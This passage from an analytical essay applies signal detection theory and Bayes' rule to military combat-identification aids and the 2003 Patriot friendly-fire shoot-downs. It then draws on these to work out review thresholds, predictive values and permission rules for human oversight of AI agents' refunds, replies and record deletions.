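To judge whether people relied on the aid appropriately, the researchers needed a standard of correct reliance. They used the threshold, or response bias. Once the aid answers "unknown", the target is more likely to be an enemy, so a sensible shooter needs less visual evidence before firing. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best threshold is

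c(best) = ln[P(friend) ÷ P(enemy)] ÷ d′

where the two probabilities are those that apply after the answer "unknown". Take a shooter with a d′ of 2. If "unknown" means an enemy two times in three, the best c is −0.35. If it means an enemy four times in five, the best c is −0.69. A person whose threshold barely moves between these two aids is relying too little on the better one, too much on the worse one, or both.

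At the first threshold, the shooter fires at 26% of the friends without working transponders, and at the second, 38%. A shooter who relies appropriately on a more reliable aid is therefore more likely to fire at each friend the aid fails to recognise, although there are fewer of them. Real armies would presumably count a dead friend as worse than a missed enemy, which would raise both thresholds.

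People who were told the aid's reliability shifted their thresholds more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. Participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves, according to *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of the Canadian defence project that included this work. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief in its reliability was not closely related to reliance on it. So a manager who asks a clerk how accurate the company's agent is may learn little about how carefully the clerk checks its work.

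A second experiment in the project varied how users switched the aid on and what form its answers took. These details changed how much people trusted the aid, but generally not how much they relied on it.

The third experiment compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability during the task. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) later published this line of work as *Beyond Identity*. One display used a symbol that faded and broke up as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. People were better at telling friends from enemies with the fading symbol. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined its answer with its reliability than when the two appeared separately.

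A company could copy this by printing the task category's measured error rate on each approval request, for example "5% of this agent's refunds are wrong". The experiments suggest that this would work better than training the clerk once or putting the figure in a manual, but the participants were not reviewing an AI agent's work.

### An aid that runs ten seconds late

Blue-force tracking gives soldiers a map of all friendly units, so they don't have to question targets one at a time. Each unit gets its position by satellite and reports it over a network, and the map shows it as a dot in blue, the colour armies use for their own side. If the map is complete and up to date, a target with no dot is probably not friendly.

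Bryant and Smith compared both kinds of aid in a simulation built from the computer game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Twenty-four volunteers, mostly defence research staff and students, guarded a checkpoint while figures walked past one at a time. Each volunteer worked without an aid, with a rifle-mounted light that turned blue for friends, and with a handheld map. Both aids raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate. The two aids did not differ significantly in hits, false alarms or discrimination.

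Bryant and Smith ran a second experiment with 24 volunteers, one of whom they excluded for poor performance. In this experiment, the map sometimes lagged by ten seconds. They note that tracking systems in the field typically lag by several minutes, but even in ten seconds a person walks about 14 metres, which is enough to leave a friend standing where the map shows nobody.

The volunteers first used an up-to-date map, then a delayed one without knowing it, then a delayed one after a warning, and finally an up-to-date one again. They shot significantly more friends with the delayed map, whether or not they knew about the delay. They still shot over 90% of enemies in all four stages.

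The warning's failure seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which disclosure helped. One possible reason is that the two kinds of information call for different responses. A user who knows that "unknown" means an enemy two times in three can demand more visual evidence before shooting, but one who knows that the map is ten seconds old has to work out where each dot has gone since, while a stranger walks towards the checkpoint. A warning that an AI agent "may use outdated data" might be just as hard to act on, and blocking the action until the data are fresh would probably be safer.

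The order of the blocks limits what the experiment can show. Every participant used the late map before hearing the warning, so some may have noticed the delay by themselves. Bryant and Smith's second experiment also had no block without a map, so it can't show whether a late map is worse than none.

They report that discrimination (d′) did not change significantly, and attribute the extra shootings to a greater readiness to fire. But if people shoot more friends and no more enemies, d′ must fall. For example, if they shoot 95% of enemies, a rise in the share of friends shot from 5% to 25% would cut d′ from 3.29 to 2.32. Unless participants also shot slightly more enemies, the experiment was probably too small to detect the fall in d′.

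### When friends and enemies look alike

Transponders and maps matter most when appearance is a poor guide. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, an earlier study on the same simulator, Bryant and Smith (2009) tested what happens when some targets have the wrong features. They recruited 30 people, although the published statistics correspond to 24. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused while walking.

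Each participant faced ten blocks, each with ten friends and ten enemies. In the first and last blocks, every figure had all the features of its own side. In each of the other eight blocks, two figures from one side had one feature of the other side. For example, two enemies might wear Canadian uniforms, or two friends might walk towards the participant as enemies normally did.

This changed performance only a little. Participants shot more than 80% of enemies in every block, with some significant differences between blocks. They shot between 15% and 25% of friends, with no significant differences between blocks. Bryant's project summary reports that false alarms rose when friends had uncertain features, but the full report does not support that.

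The report also concludes that participants became more willing to shoot when enemies had misleading features, but its own formula implies the opposite. The text describes a positive c as a tendency to shoot, but under the formula, as in the standard definition, it means reluctance to answer "enemy". The blocks with positive values were mostly those with lower hit rates, which fits the formula. Participants seem to have been more hesitant when some enemies wore friendly uniforms, and most willing to shoot when some friends walked towards them.

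Even this may not reflect a change of threshold. A participant who shot all eight ordinary enemies and spared both disguised ones would have an 80% hit rate without becoming more cautious in general. A researcher would have to count the disguised figures separately to tell these explanations apart. The same problem arises with AI task categories. If 20% of refund requests are of an unusual type and the checker misses every bad one among them, the average for all refunds will look like a slight loss of vigilance.

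The claim that discrimination stayed the same is also doubtful. The report gives identical test statistics for discrimination and false alarms, including the error term, which looks like a copying mistake because the two measures have quite different scales.

Expectations can matter as well as appearance. Bryant also describes another experiment from the Canadian project, in which 28 army reservists read a short briefing and then patrolled a simulated village. When the briefing mentioned a general threat, they reported more enemies and mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often, but they did not become significantly better at recognising real enemies. Stricter instructions had a similar effect on language models, changing how readily they refused requests without reliably improving their judgement.

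### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and estimated that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%.

Signal detection theory has no such cut-off. A person who combined the evidence ideally could benefit from any aid that was better than chance, but the benefit would be very small at low reliability. For example, a person with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time alone when signals and non-signals are equally common. An aid that is right 70% of the time could raise that to 86%, and one that is right 60% of the time could raise it only to 85%. Even slight overreliance, or the distraction of consulting the aid, would cancel out a gain that small.

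The break-even point should therefore depend on the user and the task. Someone who sees almost nothing through dark goggles can benefit from an aid that would only distract someone with a clear view. The 70% figure is best treated as a rough average over the tasks psychologists happened to study.

Kogler's 60% aid more than halved friendly fire, but this does not contradict the 70% estimate, because the two percentages measure different things. The 70% estimate refers to how often an aid is right overall, while the 60% is the share of friends that Kogler's aid recognised. If "unknown" is read as "enemy", the aid identified 87% of all targets correctly.

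A company that confuses these measures could reject a useful checker. For example, an automatic checker might confirm 60% of an agent's harmless actions as safe and never confirm a harmful one. The company could use it to skip most of its reviews at no risk, but a rule that excluded checkers below 70% might exclude it.

### From soldiers to people who supervise AI

These experiments are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. A person's threshold for firing depends on the stakes and the instructions, and the participants knew they couldn't kill anyone. In Bryant and Smith's pilot studies, volunteers worried so much about shooting their own side that they held their fire too often. The researchers told later volunteers that the enemies were planning to attack an orphanage. The friendly fire rates partly reflect that story, so they are a poor basis for predicting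 how often a clerk will approve a harmful deletion.

Enemies were also far more common in these experiments than harmful actions usually are when people supervise AI. Half to two-thirds of the targets on the firing range and in the test of misleading features were enemies, and a target appeared every few seconds. Someone reviewing a good AI agent might see one harmful action in a hundred, and could easily become less attentive than a soldier who expects an enemy at any moment.

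Small samples can reveal large effects. Kogler needed only 12 soldiers to show that a perfect aid prevents friendly fire on a range, because the rate fell from 46% to zero. But the sample was too small to establish that the aid had no effect on missed enemies, which fell from 13% to 9%. That drop might be real, and a company that handles thousands of actions a month would care about a change that small.

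The Canadian researchers wanted to test their conclusions in the field but could not. According to Bryant, they considered a large exercise at a Florida air force base in July 2008, but it gave them no way to measure the relevant decisions. The forward air controllers, who direct air strikes and whose decisions mattered most, were helping to run the exercise instead of taking part in it. Exercise organisers are also reluctant to change training plans for an experiment. Companies can run field tests more easily because they can plant test cases in a reviewer's ordinary work, as Weber and Taneja recommend.

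The dark goggles result is probably the most applicable to AI oversight. Soldiers who could see well used the aid as a second opinion, but those who could see almost nothing had to rely mostly on it, and they shot most of the friends it failed to mark. Someone who approves an AI agent's work without being able to understand it is like the soldiers who could barely see. Their approval adds little protection beyond the automatic checker's, even if they are conscientious.

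The difference between "friend" and "unknown" follows from how the device works, so it doesn't depend on experiments. It also suggests a way to set permissions. Before each deletion, a program could search the company's backups for a copy of the record. The company could let the agent proceed alone when the program finds a copy, because the deletion can be undone. A clerk should review the others, since there may be no copy or the search may have failed. If the program finds copies for 80 of the month's 100 proposed deletions, the clerk has only 20 to review.

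Here, the action stops if there is no signal. On the battlefield, the lack of a signal made a soldier more likely to shoot, so every flat battery put a friendly soldier in danger. Many automatic checkers for AI agents also let an action go ahead when there is no signal, because they raise an alarm only when they recognise something harmful. No alarm can therefore mean that the action is safe, that it is harmful in an unfamiliar way, or that the checker has crashed.

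## Why a low error rate can still mean many wrong actions

A checker that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong in most of the cases where it stops an action. This happens when the base rate is low, meaning that few of the actions it checks are wrong. For example, the balanced checker stops 90% of wrong deletions and 10% of right ones. Suppose it examines 10,000 deletions from each of four agents that differ only in how often they err.

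| Deletions that are wrong | Wrong ones stopped | Right ones stopped | Share of stops that are justified | Share of passed deletions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 99.99% |

The last two columns show the positive predictive value, which is the share of a detector's "signal" answers that are right, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of its "no signal" answers that are right.

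The checker has the same error rates in every row. But when only 1% of deletions are wrong, 11 out of 12 stops are mistakes, because the checker stops 10% of the 9,900 correct deletions (990) and 90% of the 100 wrong ones (90).

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the same results without counting cases. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

positive predictive value = *hb* ÷ [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

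negative predictive value = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) ÷ [(1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*]

In the first formula, *hb* is the share of all cases that are hits, and *f*(1 − *b*) is the share that are false alarms. For the agent that gets 1% of deletions wrong, the formula gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a signal by *h* ÷ *f*, which is 9 for the balanced checker. Odds of 1 to 99 before the alarm become 9 to 99 after it. If only 0.1% of deletions are wrong, the checker's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09% for half of its stops to be justified.

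In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) give the example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of alarms are real. The officer can't tell which alarms those are, which is a problem for their suggestion that, leaving aside the cost of a missed threat, only 16 of every 100 flagged bags need checking. The scanner is still useful because the officer can find 95 of the 100 threats in 10,000 bags by opening only the 590 it flags.

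### Patriot in the Iraq war

Patriot is an American ground-based air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. Here, the signal is an enemy missile, a hit is firing at one, and a false alarm is firing at a friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance. In 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by single aircraft), and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending.

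| | Patriot fired | Patriot did not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening missiles (9) | 9 | 0 |
| Coalition sorties (about 41,000) | 2 | about 40,998 |

The board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. The two shoot-downs of friendly aircraft killed three aircrew. In a third incident, an American pilot fired at a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy battery. According to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery had locked on to a US F-16.

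The Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, which were about 0.005% of friendly sorties but 18% of the 11 targets it fired at. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led a study of the shoot-downs, gives the same count for American units in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007).

The number of missiles that Patriot should have stopped is less certain. Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, quotes a military spokesperson who counted six more missiles that crews left alone because of where they would land. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes the analyst Victoria Samson, who found 23 launches in an Army report and concluded that Patriot should have intercepted nine more than it did. By Samson's count, the hit rate was 9 out of 18. Her count would not change the 18%, which depends only on the targets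 Patriot fired at.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If every unit had observed every sortie, there would have been 2.46 million observations and about one wrongful shoot-down per 1.2 million. Over that many observations, even a one-in-a-million chance of error on each would give a 91% chance of at least one wrongful shoot-down, if the observations were independent.

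A company can make its agent look safer by counting everything the agent left alone as a correct decision. Suppose an agent scans 100,000 records and deletes 100, of which 10 are wrong. It has erred on 0.01% of records but on 10% of deletions. The 10% rate is the relevant one for deciding whether the agent may delete records without human approval.

Even the 18% probably understates how often Patriot's alarms were false, because it leaves out the false alarms that people caught. The Register's *Patriot missile* quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit. Riggs described screens showing missiles that didn't exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. Once, a technician from the manufacturer burst into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot.

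### How a Tornado matched the description of a missile

The first aircraft that Patriot shot down was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them as the Tornado began its descent. Such missiles home on radar emissions, so the crew's radar would have been the target. The aircraft's transponder did not reply to a query, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

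The computer recognised missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, told The Register that the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the HARM, an American weapon that flies more than twice as fast as the Tornado was flying.

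Broad criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile make sense where many kinds of these missiles are likely. In Iraq, there were few real missiles to catch, but thousands of friendly aircraft had to descend to land, and the criteria could mistake them for missiles. If the enemy has no missiles of a given type, every identification of that type is false, so its positive predictive value is zero however good the radar is.

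Patriot's 11 engagements look different when split by what the computer took the target to be:

| Computer's classification | Times fired | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One case cannot establish an error rate, but planners could have foreseen before the war that real anti-radiation missiles would have a low base rate. That gave them a good reason to let crews fire at apparent ballistic missiles but require more evidence before firing at apparent anti-radiation missiles.

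The transponder check did little to correct the mistake. The aircraft's encrypted transponder had probably lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Encrypted transponders had often failed in exercises too, according to the Defense Science Board. A missing reply was therefore weak evidence of an enemy, like the "unknown" result soldiers get from a rifle-mounted aid. It was also one of the computer's criteria, so a battery crew that took it as confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice.

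The American investigation put more of the blame on the aircraft. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the battery's crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Postol doubted that the transponder had failed, because the battery had no recorded data showing that it had queried the aircraft properly. But the British inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded at any point in the mission.

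Accounts also differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, and Hawley says less than ten seconds. The Ministry adds that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A minute might have been enough to ask headquarters, but the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio.

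### When detectors agree on a mistake

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a human check. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they ordered crews to keep launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. But the system stayed in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it.

On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

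The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the military's official account, in which the command centre ordered the launch. Two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident.

Agreement between detectors is strong evidence only if they err independently. Suppose 1% of an agent's deletions are wrong. If the balanced checker stops a deletion, there is an 8% chance that the deletion is wrong. If a second, independent checker of the same quality also stops it, the odds rise by another factor of 9, which brings the chance to 45%. But if the second checker always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 8%. The Patriot batteries ran the same kind of software, and the same interference may have reached both radars, so the second report may have added very little.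 A company that checks its agent with two copies of one model has the same problem.

### Why operators trusted the automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's users could accept a very high risk of error because the alternative was nuclear destruction. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier to confuse. The Army originally advised crews not to use the automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the apparent success made the Army complacent.

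The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot missile defense system's largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but not the Iraq war, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Iraq fired nine missiles at defended areas, and two of Patriot's engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at those areas and Patriot had performed just as well, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements.

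According to Hawley, crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system "without question". The Army had evidence that contradicted this trust. Boese reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000, and that simulated attacks on friendly forces occurred in another exercise in April 2002. Tests had also shown that the software misclassified targets, but operators' training did not cover this. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors and never tested whether they could.

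Hawley had warned against the automatic mode since 1992, so he had a stake in showing that it was to blame. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system. It is less clear that better training would have saved the two aircraft. Hawley doubts that people can stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, and says it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise such systems reliably.

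### What changed after the shoot-downs

After the second shoot-down, the Air Force stopped allowing Patriot to be fired without authorisation from an Air Force controller, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to get that authorisation, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

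A narrower rule, requiring crews to get outside approval only before firing on apparent anti-radiation missiles, might have saved the Tornado, and Patriot could still have intercepted all nine ballistic missiles. But it would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer classified that aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted transponder system, sharing more data between air-defence units, and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors reduce the number of friendly aircraft that the radar could mistake for missiles, though they don't improve its ability to tell the two apart. A company could do the same by sending routine deletions, such as those of expired test accounts, through a separate channel that bypasses the agent's checker.

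The British inquiry's reviewer recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The US Army changed the software, taught operators to question the computer's classifications, and tested a new command post that would control firing. In that 2006 test, friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. A decade later, he reported that they still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

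Other air defences have made similar mistakes. In December 2024, the crew of an American cruiser mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gave no cause, pending an investigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who suspect that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet shot them down. Nothing published shows that an automatic system misclassified the aircraft.

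### One checker, different permissions

The same detector can warrant different permissions in different task categories. Suppose the company runs all its agent's work through the balanced checker, which has the same hit and false-alarm rates in every category.

| Task category | Wrong tasks a month | Wrong ones stopped | Right ones stopped | Share of stops that are justified | Wrong tasks among those passed |
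|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply drafts | 90 of 9,000 | 81 | 891 | 8% | 0.1% |
| Refunds | 45 of 900 | about 41 | about 86 | 32% | 0.6% |
| Record deletions | 10 of 100 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 1.2% |

The company has to decide what happens when the checker stops a task and when it passes one. If the checker could cancel tasks automatically, each month it would block 9 good deletions, which staff could easily redo, but also 891 good replies. Automatic cancellation may therefore be acceptable for deletions, but a clerk should review the replies the checker stops.

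A reply that the checker passes has about a 1 in 900 chance of being wrong, so the company might let the agent send it without human review. A deletion that the same checker passes has a 1 in 82 chance of being wrong, which may be too high if nobody can restore the record.

The company could also set a different threshold for each category. If it raised the threshold for replies until only 1% of good ones set off the checker, the hit rate would fall to 59%. Each month the clerk would read 142 stopped replies instead of 972, but 37 wrong replies would go out instead of 9. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is.

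When an agent improves, its checker looks worse because a larger share of its stops are needless. If the agent improved until only 1% of its deletions were wrong, the share of justified stops would fall from 50% to 8%, although the checker would still catch 90% of the wrong deletions. A manager who saw mostly needless stops might switch the checker off, and wrong deletions that go through would then rise from 0.1% to 1% of all attempted deletions. The same applies to a checker for a coding agent whose actions are nearly all harmless. The company has to recalculate predictive values whenever the base rate changes.

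### Which figures to show operators

Operators need to know how far to trust a detector, especially a weak one. In the model from *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), trusting a weak aid too much can make a person do worse than they would alone, but trusting it too little does not.

Du and colleagues tested which figures help most. Their 60 participants steered a simulated swarm of drones while checking the drones' photographs for a person. An automatic detector called out "Danger" when it found someone and otherwise stayed silent. Participants could see only one task at a time, so every look at the photographs interrupted their steering. Each participant worked with a weaker detector (d′ of 1.5) and a better one (d′ of 3). 30% of trials contained a threat.

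Each group saw one type of figure. The scores in the table are average points per trial for both tasks, out of 15.

| Figures shown | Values for the weaker detector | Silences trusted without checking, weaker detector | Silences trusted without checking, better detector | Score, weaker detector | Score, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
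| Positive and negative predictive values | 54% and 92% | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

People who saw predictive values relied most on the detector when it raised no alarm, and those who saw hit and correct-rejection rates relied on it least. The second group also scored significantly lower than the other two groups. They lost points mainly on steering, because they kept checking photographs that the detector had correctly passed. The type of figure made no significant difference to how well people detected threats, how often they followed an alarm without checking, or how much they said they trusted the detector.

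Du and colleagues consider reliance best when it matches the negative predictive value, so that a person trusts 92% of a detector's silences if 92% are right. That standard is doubtful because, if every silence looks the same, checking is worth the interruption either every time or never. The weaker detector missed a threat in 2 out of 26 silences, so a check could gain at most 0.4 points on average, and the best strategy was probably never to check. The group that saw predictive values came closest to that strategy, as well as to Du and colleagues' standard.

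The experiment gives good reason not to show operators hit rates alone. It is weaker evidence that predictive values are better than overall accuracy, because the groups shown those two measures did not score significantly differently. Overall accuracy would probably be much more misleading when threats are rare. The airport scanner, for example, classifies 95% of bags correctly, but 84% of its alarms are false.

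Earlier results are roughly consistent with this. Wang and colleagues helped people in a combat identification task by giving them a positive predictive value, which was how often "unknown" meant an enemy. According to Du and colleagues, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people an aid's hit rate and found no evidence that it helped. But when Fletcher and colleagues (2017) displayed the likelihood that a sonar signal was a real target, people did not get better at telling targets from noise.

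Du and colleagues did not tell participants the base rate, so the group with hit rates had to estimate it to work out what an alarm meant. That group might have done better if it had been given the base rate. Du and colleagues also cite evidence that people reason more accurately with counts than with percentages, so a company could tell its clerk that "of the last 100 refunds this checker stopped, 32 were wrong". The company should still record the hit and false-alarm rates, which it needs to calculate predictive values for a category with a different base rate.

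## Turning unequal costs into a permitted error rate

Whether an error rate is low enough depends on how much harm the errors do. An airport screener who overlooks a bomb can cause many deaths, which is far worse than annoying one passenger by flagging a harmless suitcase. With decision theory, we can use such differences to calculate the best threshold for a checker and the highest task error rate at which an AI should act without review.

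### The best threshold for a checker

Suppose a checker has some evidence about a proposed deletion, and correct decisions cost nothing. Given that evidence, the expected costs of its two options are

stopping the deletion: P(deletion is right) × cost of a false alarm

letting it through: P(deletion is wrong) × cost of a miss

Stopping is cheaper when the odds that the deletion is wrong exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is for a signal than for a non-signal. So the checker should answer "signal" when

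likelihood ratio > [P(non-signal) ÷ P(signal)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

where the probabilities are now the base rates. Landy derives a general version in which correct answers can also have costs or benefits. If β stands for the right-hand side, the best threshold is c = ln β ÷ d′.

The table applies this to the balanced checker (d′ of 2.56). A needless stop costs $2 of a clerk's time, and a missed error costs $5 for a reply, $100 for a refund and $5,000 for a deletion.

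| Task category | Odds against an error | False-alarm cost ÷ miss cost | β | Best hit rate | Best false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply drafts | 99 | 0.4 | 39.6 | 44% | 0.3% |
| Refunds | 19 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 95% | 18% |
| Record deletions | 9 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 | 99.97% | 82% |

The checker should flag a reply only when it is almost certainly bad, even though this misses more than half of the bad replies. It should stop almost every deletion, so the company might as well have a clerk read them all.

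The threshold should be high when signals are rare and low when misses have serious consequences. Landy points out that baggage screeners and radiologists face both conditions at once, and cites evidence that people choose thresholds badly when the share of cases with a signal is far from half. This is a good reason to calculate the threshold instead of leaving it to the clerk's instinct.

### The break-even error rate

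The same reasoning can settle whether a whole task category needs review. Let *e* be the task error rate, *C* the cost of an uncaught error, *r* the cost of a review and *h* the share of errors that review catches. The expected cost per task is

acting alone: *eC*

being reviewed: *r* + *e*(1 − *h*)*C*

Acting alone is cheaper when *ehC* is less than *r*, which means that review prevents less harm than it costs. Rearranged, the AI should act alone when

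*e* < *r* ÷ (*hC*)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. Suppose a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors in every category, slightly more than the 70% of wrong deletions the clerk caught.

| Task category | Cost of an uncaught error | Break-even error rate | Measured error rate | Cost per task, alone | Cost per task, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply drafts | $5 | 50% | 1% | $0.05 | $2.01 |
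| Refunds | $100 | 2.5% | 5% | $5 | $3 |
| Record deletions | $5,000 | 0.05% | 10% | $500 | $102 |

The error rate for reply drafts is well below the permitted rate, while the rates for refunds and deletions are above it. Over a month, letting the agent do everything alone would cost $54,950, reviewing everything would cost $30,990, and reviewing only refunds and deletions would cost $13,350.

The 50% limit for replies is too high to take literally, because it assumes that the cost of an error, *C*, stays fixed. A bad reply might cost $5 when 1 in 100 is bad, but if half were bad, customers would leave and each error would cost far more.

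The rule also ignores good tasks that the reviewer stops by mistake. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) includes these in its criterion for choosing between a person and a machine, which uses the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the costs and the base rate. If the clerk wrongly stops 20% of good refunds and each one costs $5 to sort out, the limit for refunds rises from 2.5% to about 3.7%, which the agent would still fail to meet.

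Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) models reviewed work as having a fixed error rate, regardless of its quality before review. The limit then becomes that error rate plus *r* ÷ *C*. If reviewed refunds are always wrong 1% of the time, the limit is 3%, and reviewing an agent that errs on 0.5% of refunds would be worse than not reviewing it, even if the review were free. This version fits a clerk who redoes each decision from scratch, while the version with *h* fits one who only looks for mistakes.

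### When reviewed work is still too costly

The break-even rate only compares reviewed work with unreviewed work, and both can lose money. Reviewed deletions are much cheaper than unreviewed ones, but each still loses the company about $102, of which $100 comes from errors the clerk misses. The company therefore also needs the option of withholding the task from the AI.

Suppose an employee can handle a deletion from scratch for $15 and gets 0.1% of them wrong. That costs $20 per deletion. The best choice then depends on the agent's error rate:

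- below 0.05%, the agent should act alone;
- from 0.05% to 1.8%, the agent should propose deletions and a clerk should review them;
- above 1.8%, the employee should do the work without the agent.

At a 10% error rate, the agent should not handle deletions. The company could also leave the records in place if deleting one is worth less than $20.

A weak reviewer makes the third option more important, because a small *h* raises the break-even rate. If the clerk catches only 10% of bad refunds, the limit for refunds rises from 2.5% to 20%, and the agent passes. Its refunds are no safer than before and still lose $5 each on average, but a $2 review now prevents only $0.50 of that loss. By the same calculation, if the clerk caught fewer than 1 in 250 wrong deletions, letting the agent delete records alone would be cheaper than reviewing its deletions, even though each one would lose $500 on average.

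An organisation should never read a high limit as a sign of safety. It should also compare the cost of the cheaper option with the value of the task, and it has to measure *h* instead of assuming it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that when approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its written policy states. Besides planting test cases, it recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals.

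### Chow's rule: deciding case by case

A category's error rate is an average, and some cases within it are riskier than others. Suppose 800 of the month's 900 refunds are routine and 1% of those are wrong, while 37 of the other 100 are wrong. The overall rate is still 5%. If the agent pays the routine refunds without review, the clerk reviews only the other 100 instead of all 900, and the total cost falls from $2,700 to $1,740 a month.

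The standard rule for such choices goes back to C.-K. Chow, who studied pattern recognition in the 1950s. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) works out how a system's error rate falls as it declines more cases. Under Chow's rule, a system should decline to answer when the probability of its best answer is below

1 − (cost of declining ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, the break-even rule for a single case is that the agent should act without review only when it is at least 98% likely to be right. This assumes the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors (*h* = 80%), the threshold is 97.5%.

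*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to determine which side of the threshold a case is on, not its exact probability. Even that is hard if the system's estimates are biased. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

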